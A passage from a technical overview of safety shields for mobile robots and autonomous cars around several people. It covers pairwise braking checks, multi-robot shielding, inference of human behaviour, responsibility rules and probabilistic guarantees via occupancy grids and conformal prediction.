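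If the shield allows the robot's proposed action, it has just checked that everyone can brake safely, so every pair can too. If the robot brakes, the people who had safe plans still have them, provided they anticipated what everyone else did. The others are braking, and any two who are braking are still on a path the shield has checked. Every pair therefore meets one of the conditions at the next turn, and no two of them touch.

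### Where the one-person proof fails

People must now also anticipate each other. Suppose Ana is crossing in front of the robot, close behind Ben. She could have stopped before reaching the robot's path, but she walks on because she will be across before the robot gets there. The robot starts to brake, as she expected. Then Ben stops suddenly, perhaps because a cyclist has appeared in front of him.

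If Ana hadn't allowed for this, she has to stop in the robot's path. She no longer has a safe plan, and the state is not recoverable, because the robot can't stop before it reaches her. The one-person proof requires either that she has a safe plan or that the state is recoverable. The robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the shield has no further action available.

In this example, Ben took a backup action, as the theory requires. The one-person proof fails because it requires Ana to anticipate only the robot's backup action. With several people, each person must also anticipate the backup actions of all the others.

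Even this isn't quite enough for a complete proof. Two people approaching the same corner may each keep walking because they expect the other to brake, and then neither does. People must therefore also anticipate what others do when they aren't braking. Only the robot may do something unexpected, because its shield first checks that everyone could still stop. People don't make this check before they change direction.

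Each of the $N$ people has to anticipate the robot and the $N-1$ other people, which makes $N^2$ expectations in total. A single person has one expectation, while a group of ten has 100.

Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. Drivers learn to leave room in case the car in front brakes, although rear-end collisions show that they often don't. Pedestrians can stop within a step or two, so the person behind needs little warning. But the proof requires everyone to keep track of all the people who could affect their plans, and in a busy hall people look at phones, talk and walk backwards.

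### From exponential growth to 55 checks

The extended shield has to compare the robot with each person and each person with every other person. The number of pairs is

$$N + \frac{N(N-1)}{2} = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}.$$

For ten people, there are 10 pairs that include the robot and 45 that don't, or 55 in all. The next table compares the number of pairs with the size of the value table in the joint game, using three variables per person and 100 grid points per variable:

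| People | Pairs to check at each decision | Grid points in the joint game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 3 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 15 | $10^{30}$ |
| 10 | 55 | $10^{60}$ |
| 20 | 210 | $10^{120}$ |

The robot has to repeat the checks at every decision, while it would calculate the grid only once. The checks still take little computation. With a horizon of 20 time steps, ten people require 1,100 comparisons between pairs of rectangles.

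As in the braking check, checking pairs is sufficient because the shield fixes the robot's manoeuvre before testing it. It then only has to determine whether anyone's possible path crosses anyone else's.

The shield could consider only the $N$ pairs that include the robot if bumping into each other did not affect people. But someone knocked off balance may fall in front of the robot. A person may also hesitate to brake with someone close behind, which would undermine the assumption that people brake.

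However, the extra checks could make the robot extremely cautious. Two friends walking side by side fail the test if either might veer while braking. The shield would then stop the robot, even if the robot is on the other side of the hall and its braking makes no difference to them.

Such failures become more common as the number of people grows. Suppose each pair passes the check 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. With ten people, the 10 pairs that include the robot all pass about 90 percent of the time, but all 55 pairs pass only about 58 percent of the time. A practical shield would probably ignore people who are far from the robot and treat companions as a single group. The proof would then have to assume that the ignored pairs don't push anyone into the robot's path.

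### When one robot's braking endangers another

If all the agents are robots under central control, the shield does not have to rely on an expectation that the others will brake. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends model predictive shielding to this case. Treating the whole group as one large robot would be simplest, but then every robot would have to brake whenever any one of them was in danger.

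MAMPS (multi-agent model predictive shielding) checks recoverability separately for each robot. A state is recoverable *for robot $i$* if that robot comes to rest without a collision when all the robots use their backup policies. The state as a whole is recoverable if it is recoverable for every robot.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with three robots. The middle one is about to hit an obstacle, so the shield makes it brake. But the robot on the right would now run into the middle one, so it has to brake as well. The robot on the left is unaffected and can continue.

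The MAMPS shield works out which robots have to brake without testing every combination, of which there are $2^N$ for $N$ robots, or 1,024 for ten. It starts by letting every robot follow its learned policy for one step, and simulates what would happen if they all then switched to their backups. If any robots would not recover, it makes them brake immediately and repeats the simulation. If the result is still unsafe and there are no more robots to switch, it makes every robot brake.

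Each round switches at least one more robot to braking, so the shield needs at most $N+1$ simulations, or 11 for ten robots. The search may brake more robots than necessary because it never switches one back. It still always finds a safe answer, because the present state is recoverable, meaning that everyone can brake safely, and the search tries this if nothing else works. The proof then continues as it does for a single robot.

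Zhang and colleagues tested groups of three and four simulated robots among three or four obstacles, with 500 episodes for each combination. The robots' neural networks had learned to reach their goals and avoid collisions. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot without a shield stayed safe for a whole episode less than half the time. Both MAMPS and the simple group shield prevented every collision.

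Robots reached their goals much more often with MAMPS than with the group shield, in many cases by a factor of about ten. With three robots, MAMPS came close to the success rate of the unshielded networks, but with four it fell well below. Zhang and colleagues think the drop occurs because conflicts between robots become much more common, so the robots spend more time braking.

The test area probably contributed to this. It was 2 units wide, and the robots could reach a speed of 3 but brake at only 1, so they needed 4.5 units to stop from top speed. The shield could never let them use most of their speed, so the results don't show how quickly performance would fall with each extra robot in a larger space.

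MAMPS would not work with people, because it has to control every agent. Its simulation uses each robot's next action, and nobody knows a pedestrian's next action. More importantly, the proof depends on the shield being able to make every agent brake. With one robot and ten people, the shield can make only the robot brake. If Ana also has to stop, we can only assume that she will.

### Robots that share their plans

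More recent work removes the central controller but still requires every agent to cooperate. In *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), each robot always has a *committed trajectory*, a planned path that ends in a backup manoeuvre it can continue forever, and sends this path to its neighbours. Before changing its path, a robot must check the new one against all the paths it has received. If it finds no safe alternative, it keeps to its existing path.

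The proof considers one path change at a time. If all the committed paths are safe together and one robot replaces its path with another that avoids the rest, the paths are still safe together. This requires that no two neighbouring robots change their paths at the same moment.

A robot can only check paths it knows about, so Vielmetti and colleagues limit how far each path may go. Every path has to stay within a distance $R$ of the place where the robot planned it. Suppose one robot is making a new plan while another is following an old one. The second robot may already be $R$ from the place where it made its plan and could end up $R$ away on the other side, so it can move up to $2R$ from where it is now. The first robot can move $R$. If the two must stay $\delta$ apart, only robots within

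$$3R + \delta$$

of each other can come into conflict. A radio with this range is therefore enough to guarantee safety for the whole group.

Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles that moved at constant speed and could not stop, so the backup manoeuvre was to circle in place. Over five runs of each scenario, no two vehicles came too close. All of them reached their goals except in the 128-vehicle scenario, where 3 percent did not because a group of vehicles blocked each other.

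Computing time depends on how many vehicles are nearby, not on the size of the whole group. With 32 vehicles in an area of about 100 by 100 units, each had 4.7 neighbours on average, and a new plan took 1.4 milliseconds on a laptop. In denser traffic, planning takes longer and fails more often.

*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) uses a similar method for aircraft flying in formation over cities. Its proof also depends on the aircraft sharing their committed paths in time, and they have to make their first plans one after another.

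Other methods divide the safety requirement among the agents. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives each agent its own shield and uses *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which one agent's shield can rely on the guarantees of another agent's shield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent a local obligation, chosen so that the whole system is safe if all the agents meet theirs. The agents then learn which of several approved sets of obligations lets them perform best.

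The expectation that people will brake is similar to such an obligation, but pedestrians have not agreed to it and may not know it exists. They also don't announce their paths in advance. A workplace can partly address these problems by training its staff in how the robots behave and what to do near them, which is not possible in a public hall.

In a building with several robots and people, a designer could combine two methods. The robots would tell each other the paths they have committed to, each ending in a stop, and each robot would also check a new path against every place people could reach before it stops. The robots would then avoid each other as long as their communication works, and no robot would be moving if a person touched it. This proof needs only a limit on how fast people can move, but the braking check would again force the robots to move slowly in a crowd.

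## How much is gained by assuming less than the worst about people?

A robot can drive much closer to people if it guards against fewer of their possible actions. In the hall, a robot driving at 1 m/s towards someone who may walk at up to 1.5 m/s needs a gap of 3.1 metres. If the person will not walk faster than 0.5 m/s, 1.1 metres is enough. The shield solves the same game as before with a smaller set of human actions, and the proof holds as long as the person's actions stay within that set. A designer can justify the smaller set by having the robot watch the person, or by relying on rules that people ought to follow.

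### Inferring whether a driver will give way

When a robot car merges into a roundabout, an approaching driver may slow down to let it in or may keep going. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, describe such encounters as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one driver, the leader, chooses a path knowing that the other, the follower, will adapt to it. They assume that each driver wants to make progress, drive smoothly and avoid a collision, so they no longer treat the human as an opponent who wants to crash.

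The model gives each path the human might take a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R_H}$, where $R_H$ is the human's reward for the path and $\beta$ measures how closely the human follows the model. With a large $\beta$, the human nearly always takes the path with the highest reward, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, all paths become equally likely. The robot watches the other car and updates its belief about the driver's role (leader or follower) and about three possible values of $\beta$.

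It then discards every path with a probability of 0.001 or less and finds the highest and lowest acceleration and turn rate among the remaining paths. These limits define the restricted action set, and the robot looks up a matching backward reachable tube. If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the lowest $\beta$ becomes the most probable, few paths are discarded, and the set widens towards the full range.

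Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each type of driver in two traffic scenes. The table gives the average number of time steps per encounter in which the shield took control:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: full set / restricted set | Motorway: full set / restricted set |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 / 4.7 | 28.3 / 9.2 |
| Follows it imprecisely | 29.8 / 7.3 | 43.2 / 17.4 |
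| Ignores the robot | 42.1 / 41.7 | 64.8 / 62.3 |

The robot's reward rose by 28 percent in the roundabout and 24 percent on the motorway when drivers followed the model. As expected, it did not rise when drivers ignored the robot. No collisions occurred, but 20 encounters are too few to rule out a collision rate of up to about 14 percent.

Two further tests show what each part of the method contributes. When the robot always relied on the leader-follower model and never widened the set, 25 percent of encounters with a driver who ignored it ended in a collision. When the robot could widen the set but assumed that people never react to robots, its shield intervened about as often as with the full set, even though the driver was trying to cooperate.

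The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars. The restricted tube was less cautious than the full one, although real drivers still entered states it marks as unsafe. All these tests involved one robot and one human driver.

A weakness of the method is that the restricted set depends on the robot's plan. A driver who slows down because the robot is merging may speed up again if the shield aborts the merge, but the tube applies the same limits throughout the evasive manoeuvre.

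### Looking up a set for the current level of confidence

A stored collection of tubes covers only a few combinations of limits. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats the quantities that may change as extra state variables, so one calculation produces a family of sets. The robot looks up the one it needs while driving.

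In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) apply this to a human driver. A neural network, Trajectron++, predicts a probability distribution for the driver's acceleration and steering. When the driver does something the network predicted was unlikely, a confidence parameter $\beta$ falls from 1 towards 0.03, and the robot multiplies the variance of the prediction by $1/\beta$. It then takes the central range of each control and looks up where the car could go in the next three seconds. With these ranges as variables, the problem has 14 dimensions, so they solve it with DeepReach. A lookup takes about 4 milliseconds, but the answer is a neural approximation.

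They tested the method on two scenes from recorded traffic in which Trajectron++ predicts badly. In one, a car makes a U-turn from the outside lane, and in the other, a car drives past a stop sign. The robot car approaches at 21 m/s in both. With the confidence parameter, it detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line in the first scene and 48 metres before it in the second, and stopped smoothly both times. Without the parameter, it detected the danger at 10 and 6 metres and crashed both times despite full braking.

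The car needs 22 metres to stop from that speed at full braking. The warning could therefore have come at most 1.4 seconds later in the first scene and 1.2 seconds later in the second. Nakamura and Bansal also chose the lowest value of $\beta$ by hand to make these same two scenes safe.

Nakamura and Bansal's method excludes some of the person's possible actions even at the lowest confidence. At full confidence, the range for each control covers only the middle 7.5 percent of the predicted distribution, a value they chose so that the reachable sets would resemble those from earlier sampling methods. At the lowest confidence, the range is almost six times as wide but still covers only about 41 percent of the original distribution. They tested the method with one human driver whom the robot had to avoid, and they leave cases with several people to future work.

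### Does the wider set come back in time?

The guarantee fails when the robot's inference about people is wrong, and people are hardest to predict when they do something sudden. The usual reply is that the robot can limit the damage by detecting the poor fit and returning to the full set of human actions, but this works only if it detects the poor fit early enough.

Suppose the shield in the hall assumes a top walking speed of 0.5 m/s and lets the robot drive at 1 m/s to within 2 metres of someone, who then starts walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. Even if the shield immediately widens the person's action set, the robot needs 3.1 metres of separation and has only 2. Widening the set is the correct fallback, but it comes too late because the state is already inside the tube for the wider set.

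The robot needs a warning before the person speeds up. Let $w_0$ be the speed the shield assumes, $w$ the speed the person can really reach, and $s$ the length of the warning. If the robot brakes as soon as the warning comes, the gap it needs is

$$\frac{(v+w)^2}{2a} - (w-w_0)\,s,$$

as long as this is more than the gap for $w_0$ alone. In the hall, each second of warning saves a metre. With half a second the robot needs 2.6 metres, with one second 2.1 metres, and with two seconds the 1.1 metres that the restricted set requires anyway. Without a warning it saves nothing. If the robot notices late and keeps driving, every tenth of a second adds another 25 centimetres.

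A shield that has to withstand any change of behaviour without warning must therefore use the full action set all the time. The driver who ignored the robot in the tests by Tian and colleagues was a fairly easy case, because that driver kept the same controls throughout and the poor fit was visible from the start. A driver who first gives way and then accelerates would be a much harder test of the fallback.

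### Putting the robot's belief into the game

Instead of hoping that the robot notices in time, a designer can include its learning in the safety calculation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, extend the state to $z = (x, b)$, where $x$ is the physical state and $b$ is the robot's belief about what type of person it has met. In their example, someone crossing a road is either a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. Each type $\theta$ has its own set of actions $\mathcal{U}^H_\theta$, and the robot protects itself only against the types it considers likely enough:

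$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}^H(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon}\mathcal{U}^H_\theta(x), \qquad V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u^R}\min_{u^H\in\hat{\mathcal{U}}^H(z)} V(z')\Big\}.$$

The next state $z'$ includes the updated belief, so every action now both moves someone and gives the robot information. The worst-case person tries to keep the robot uncertain for as long as that is useful, and the robot may choose a movement that makes the person reveal their type. A type excluded because its probability fell below the threshold $\epsilon$ is considered again as soon as its probability rises back above it, and the value function already accounts for this.

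The proof requires another form of the warning time, which Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*. Whenever the person acts, the robot must already assign a probability of at least $\epsilon$ to some type that could take that action.

They solved a five-variable version of the game on a grid and ran 1,000 trials with each method. They then repeated the trials with a person who broke the hypothesis by taking actions from types with probabilities as low as 0.05, below the threshold of 0.2.

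| What the robot protects itself against | Hypothesis holds: failures, time | Hypothesis broken: failures, time |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable type only | 11%, 4.5 s | 16.4%, 4.5 s |
| All types currently above the threshold | 3.1%, 5.2 s | 3.7%, 5.1 s |
| The same, with future beliefs in the game | 0%, 4.7 s | 3.3%, 4.8 s |
| All types at all times | 0%, 6.3 s | 0%, 6.3 s |

Including the belief in the game cut the crossing time by a quarter compared with the full action set, without reducing safety while the hypothesis held. The second and third rows use the same threshold, so the difference between them comes from calculating in advance how the belief may change. But when the hypothesis failed, most of that safety advantage disappeared.

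Hu applied the idea in 2026 to a larger version of the same road crossing, with 18 variables. Seven describe the car and the person, and 11 represent the robot's beliefs about two types of road user and nine possible destinations. Adversarial reinforcement learning produces the value function and the evasive policy, but the designer still chooses the action set for each type and the rule that updates the belief. The opponent learned on its own to deceive the robot by moving in ways that kept the robot's belief close to evenly split.

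Hu's main contribution is a way to verify such a filter. Most failures follow a wrong inference by the robot, but a direct test with random encounters can reach a higher safety level only by shrinking the safe set everywhere, even where the inference works well. Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the robot's inference will hold for the whole encounter. Hu then verified the filter only where the classifier predicts that the inference will hold.

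In 20,000 simulated encounters, failures fell from 438 with the direct test to 107 with the classifier. The certified safety level over ten seconds rose from 97.34 to 99.21 percent, with a one-in-100,000 chance that the test result is misleading. In 101 of the 107 remaining failures, the inference was wrong despite the classifier. On separate test data, the classifier rejected 4.67 percent of starting states.

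These percentages apply only to the simulated opponent. When the classifier rejects a state, the robot has to hand over control or switch to a more cautious filter that is certified for that state. Such a filter may be hard to find, since the filter that always assumed the widest bounds was much less safe in the same road crossing.

### Planning around the shield

Predictions can also save time without weakening the guarantee. *SHARP*, by Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, keeps the shield guarding against the full set of human actions and uses predictions only to plan a path on which the shield will rarely need to intervene. If a prediction is wrong, the robot loses time but the shield still works.

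An ordinary planner doesn't account for the shield. It may try to overtake a car that is drifting between lanes by approaching close behind it, and the shield then repeatedly brakes hard. The planner in *SHARP* simulates the shield while planning. For each of several possible human movements, it computes whether the shield would intervene and how much the evasive action would reduce performance, then chooses the path with the best expected performance. It also accounts for the extra information the robot will have about the driver's intentions a moment later.

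The researchers tested it in simulated overtaking and at a simulated intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories for each. They also ran 50 overtaking trials with a simulated driver who reacted to the robot, although the planner assumes that drivers don't react. Across all the tests, the planner improved performance by at least 16 percent compared with one that tried to avoid collisions but did not account for the shield. Planning took 60 milliseconds on average.

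Every test had one human. If each person has ten possible combinations of intention and action at each step, one person has 100,000 possible futures over five steps, and two people have 10 billion. The planner keeps at most 70 points in its tree of possible futures, so it would predict a smaller share of the shield's interventions as people were added. The robot would remain as safe as its shield, but the saving would probably shrink.

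Another way to achieve this is to train the robot with the shield already in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for four-legged robots that try to run past an opponent to a touchdown line. The paper proves that if both players have perfect shields, an equilibrium strategy learned with the shields in place is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game, provided both players act safely. In simulation, the robot trained this way won more often than robots trained with eight other methods. However, the game has only one opponent, and pedestrians make no commitment to act safely.

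### Rules of responsibility

A car surrounded by other cars on a busy road cannot avoid a collision if they all close in. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, conclude from this that no robot car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident. They instead propose *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which is designed to guarantee that the car will never cause one. RSS turns the legal idea of reasonable care into mathematical rules about following distance, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding accidents that others would cause.

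The best-known rule gives the distance that a car must keep from the one in front. Suppose the rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ during its response time $\rho$ and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more. The distance it needs is its own worst stopping distance minus the shortest stopping distance of the front car:

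$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of half a second, $a_{\max}=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the distance is about 40 metres.

The rule works for any number of cars in a lane, unlike the pairwise methods that fail in the corridor. Each driver is responsible only for the gap ahead. If one driver brakes, the driver behind has to brake too, and the next driver back has already left room for that. No car has conflicting duties, so a line of $N$ cars needs only $N-1$ checks, and nobody collides if everyone complies. The gain from assuming compliance is that safety can be proved, which is impossible under worst-case assumptions because the car in the middle has no safe state.

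*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the rules for pairs of cars in a formal logic for systems that combine software with physical motion. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to use the distance rule as a shield. The car brakes as the rule prescribes when the gap becomes too small, and returns to its ordinary controller once there is clearly enough room.

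RSS proofs cover one traffic situation at a time. They also require all the vehicles involved to meet certain constraints, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out. If another driver breaks the rules, a collision can still happen. The robot is then not to blame, which matters for liability but does not protect a passenger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, but what counts as reasonable depends on limits they leave to discussion with regulators.

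Blame can also be hard to assign. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that when cars receive delayed information, two of them may disagree about when a situation became dangerous, and therefore about which car failed to respond.

A reachability calculation can also include responsibility directly. In a merging example, *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the car already in the lane tighter limits on steering and acceleration than the merging car. The unsafe set then reflects the merging driver's duty to leave enough space. Choosing the limits still requires a judgement about each driver's duties. That judgement has much less basis in a hall, where pedestrians have no lanes or agreed right of way.

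### Three types of behaviour and five people

Inference becomes harder as people are added, because the robot has to consider combinations of types. Suppose each person may be strolling, hurrying or about to stop. The robot then has three hypotheses for one person, $3^5 = 243$ for five people and 59,049 for ten. If it treats people independently, it needs only three hypotheses per person, or 15 for five people and 30 for ten.

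If the shield allows each person every action of every type that is still above the threshold, it covers all combinations of those actions, however the people influence each other. Assuming independence is still risky, because the shield may have dropped a type that another person's action makes more likely. Suppose the robot has watched Ana stroll along and has ruled out a sudden sidestep as too improbable. Ben then turns and walks straight at her, and she steps aside into the robot's path. A joint belief could have made the sidestep more probable as soon as Ben turned, but a separate belief about Ana changes only once she moves, so the robot gets no earlier warning.

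Modelling how people influence each other can also make the robot's predictions wrong. In the stop-sign scene that Nakamura and Bansal used, the cars around the offending driver stayed where they were, so Trajectron++ predicted that the driver would wait too.

A designer could have the robot keep joint beliefs only for people close enough to affect each other. The robot would then need $9 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 18$ hypotheses for two companions and three strangers. This relies on the robot recognising who is reacting to whom.

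Belief-space filters also need more computation because they include beliefs in the game's state. With three types, each person adds two belief variables even if the robot treats everyone independently, since the three probabilities sum to one. In the simplest model of movement, each person then adds four variables instead of two. At 100 grid points per variable, an extra person multiplies the table's size by 100 million instead of 10,000. A joint belief about five people would need 242 variables for the probabilities alone.

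Restricted action sets combine more easily with the braking check. If a robot driving at 1 m/s can infer that everyone nearby will stay below 0.8 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, the clear distance it needs around its stopping point falls from 2.36 to 1.48 metres. At 0.2 people per square metre, the robot may then drive at full speed in 25 percent of random arrangements of people, up from 3 percent. Computation still grows linearly with the number of people, but the guarantee now holds only if every inference is right.

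Methods that infer or restrict human actions are rarely tested with several people at once. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, simulated a robot among one to ten people. Their robot predicts each person's path and plans for the worst deviation from it within a limit set by the designer. A larger limit led to fewer collisions but longer journeys. The planner searches for the worst deviation by random sampling and may miss it, so the method gives no hard guarantee. They also tested the method on a small drone that circled a room while 24 volunteers, one at a time, walked around in it. The drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often than with a competing planner, and completed at least as many circuits.

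Robots can learn about each other more reliably than about people, because a robot's safety filter reacts in a known way. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) let each robot work out the others' safety constraints from how their filters change their movements. They proved that the estimates converge under certain conditions and tested the method on four-legged robots. Pedestrians have no filter with a known structure, so the robot has to guess both what they want and how they will protect themselves.

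## What can be promised as a probability, and how does it change with each person?

A designer can promise that the chance of a collision stays below a stated limit, such as 1 percent, instead of ruling out collisions for every movement people could make. For each person, the robot predicts a region that will very probably contain them, and it plans a path that avoids all the regions. A collision can then happen only if somebody leaves their region.

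These regions can be much smaller than the worst-case ones. Someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds. But if half of the robot's predictions are accurate to within 47 centimetres and the errors follow a bell curve, a disc with a radius of 1.2 metres contains the person 99 percent of the time. Each extra person is one more who might leave their region, so either the regions have to be larger or the promise has to be weaker.

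### A probability map for each person

SCAFFOLD, a system that Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, describe, plans paths for several robots among several people. Its predictions come from a *noisy-rational* model, in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that bring them closer to their goals. Person $i$ takes action $u_i$ with probability

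$$P(u_i \mid x;\, \beta_i, \theta_i) \;\propto\; e^{\beta_i Q_i(x, u_i;\, \theta_i)},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's goal and $Q_i$ measures how well the action serves it. The robot updates its beliefs about $\theta_i$ and the confidence parameter $\beta_i$ after every observed movement. As in the driver model by Tian and colleagues, low values of $\beta_i$ become more probable when someone's behaviour fits the model badly, and the prediction spreads out.

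The robot stores its prediction of each person's movement as an *occupancy grid*, a map whose cells hold the probability that the person will be there at a given time. To check a planned position, the robot adds up the probabilities in all the cells it might cover. Those cells include a margin for drifting off the path, and Bajcsy and colleagues calculate that margin in advance with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A worst-case bound therefore covers the robot's own movement, and only the people's movements are treated probabilistically.

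Let $C_i$ be the event that the robot overlaps person $i$ at a given moment. The chance that it hits at least one of $N$ people is exactly

$$P(C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_N) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} P\big(\neg C_i \mid \neg C_1, \dots, \neg C_{i-1}\big).$$

Each factor is the chance of missing person $i$ if the robot has missed everyone before them in the list. Calculating these factors requires the joint probability of all the people's positions. On a map with 1,000 cells, ten people have $10^{30}$ possible arrangements. SCAFFOLD therefore treats people as independent, which gives

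$$P(C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_N) \approx 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - P(C_i)\big).$$

This needs only one grid per person at each moment, so ten people take 10,000 numbers per moment. The planner rejects a path if the result exceeds a threshold at any moment along it.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the system with two small quadcopters and two volunteers in a room with motion-capture cameras. The volunteers had to walk around each other to reach their goals, which the model didn't account for. The predictions spread out as they did, and one quadcopter waited for a person to pass. In a simulation with five robots and ten people on part of a university campus, all the robots reached their goals. Each two-second prediction took about 0.15 seconds per person to compute, and a computer can run the predictions for different people in parallel. The tests show that the method runs fast enough, but they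 are far too few to check a collision probability of 1 percent.

### Ten people at 1 percent each

The independence formula shows how quickly small risks add up. The last column of this table gives the risk the robot can accept from each person if the total must stay at 1 percent.

| People | Total risk at 1% each | Risk allowed per person for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.50% |
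| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |

If people are not independent, the true total for ten people can be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. It is 1 percent if all ten would get in the way on the same occasions, for example because they walk as a group, and 10 percent if no two ever get in the way together. The upper limit is the sum of the individual risks, known as the *union bound*. The independence formula is therefore too low by at most 0.4 percentage points here.

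A more serious problem is that the individual risks can be wrong, because the model predicts each person's motion as if nobody else were there. Like the separate beliefs about Ana and Ben, it can't show that one person is about to cause another to step aside. Bajcsy and colleagues expect the confidence parameter to compensate for this, but they call that expectation a hypothesis.

Bansal and colleagues make the prediction less dependent on exact probabilities. Their robot discards unlikely actions and treats the rest as equally possible. This helps if the robot's initial belief is wrong, but the method no longer gives a probability of collision, and it covers only one person.

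SCAFFOLD's threshold also applies to single moments, not to the whole path. If the risk is 1 percent at each of 20 moments, the risk for the whole path is between 1 and 20 percent. Even if the risk of each complete two-second plan were limited to 1 percent, it would add up over a longer trip. A one-minute trip contains 30 such periods, and if they were independent, the total risk could reach 26 percent.

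A safe plan for the next two seconds also doesn't guarantee that the robot will find another one afterwards. The braking check solves this problem by making every plan end with the robot stopped. Bajcsy and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

### Predicting five people in real time

Faster hardware has made it practical to predict the movements of more people this way. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with random sampling on a graphics card. The computer makes 8,192 copies of a person, assigns each copy a goal and a value of $\beta$ drawn from the robot's current probability estimates, and moves each one according to the noisy-rational model. The share of copies that end up in a cell is the estimated probability that the person will be there.

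A ten-step prediction for one person took 8 milliseconds, or about 125 predictions per second. On an ordinary processor, a plain Python version was about 300 times slower and a compiled version about 30 times slower. In tests with a real robot, predictions for everyone were updated 45 times per second with two people and 11 times per second with five, or roughly 11 and 18 milliseconds per person. Part of the increase in time per person came from the five-person test including more possible goals and displaying the predictions.

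The robot drove around a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at an average of 0.7 m/s with one planner and at up to 1.1 m/s with another. At first it was too cautious among several people, because the predictions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that people who were standing still would not suddenly walk fast. This is usually reasonable, but the predictions then leave out sudden fast starts, which give the robot the least warning.

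Lu and colleagues combine the people's maps by keeping only the highest probability in each cell, which can greatly understate the risk. If five people each have a 9 percent chance of being in a cell, the combined map shows 9 percent, but the chance that at least one of them is there is 38 percent if their positions are independent. The researchers observed some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and reality. They also noticed that people often changed their paths in response to the robot.

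### Turning past errors into regions

The probabilities in these maps are only as accurate as the model of human behaviour. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method developed by Vladimir Vovk and others, avoids this problem by measuring how wrong the predictions have been. It works with any predictor, including a neural network.

Suppose a designer has recorded 99 encounters and measured the prediction error in each. If the next encounter happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is the largest is at most 1 percent. A region whose radius equals the largest of the 99 recorded errors therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of containing the person.

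Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use the general form of this rule. For $k$ recorded errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the radius is the $p$-th smallest error, with

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If $p$ is greater than $k$, there are too few recordings to make the promise. The required radius is then infinite (Binny and Dixit, 2025, *Who Moved My Distribution?*). The promise needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ recordings, rounded up, which is 99 for a failure probability of 1 percent.

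The 99 percent is an average over all the sets of recordings the designer might have collected, and some sets happen to contain only small errors. With 99 recordings, there is a 5 percent chance that the true failure rate is above 3 percent. To be 95 percent sure that it is at most 1 percent, the designer needs 299 recordings. The calculation is the same as for testing a neural value function with random encounters.

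### One percent over ten people and twenty steps

A robot that predicts the movements of ten people over twenty time steps makes 200 predictions. Suppose the designer wants all 200 predicted regions to be right at once with a probability of 99 percent. The designer can divide the allowed 1 percent chance of error equally among the regions. By the union bound, this works even if the errors are related, but each region may then be wrong with a probability of at most 0.005 percent. Calibrating such a region takes at least 19,999 recorded encounters, and each further person adds another 2,000.

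The designer can instead record only the largest of the 200 errors in each encounter. The rule then applies to this one number, so 99 encounters are enough, however many people there are. But the resulting radius applies to every person at every step, so the robot must leave as much space around everyone a tenth of a second from now as it leaves around the hardest person to predict two seconds from now.

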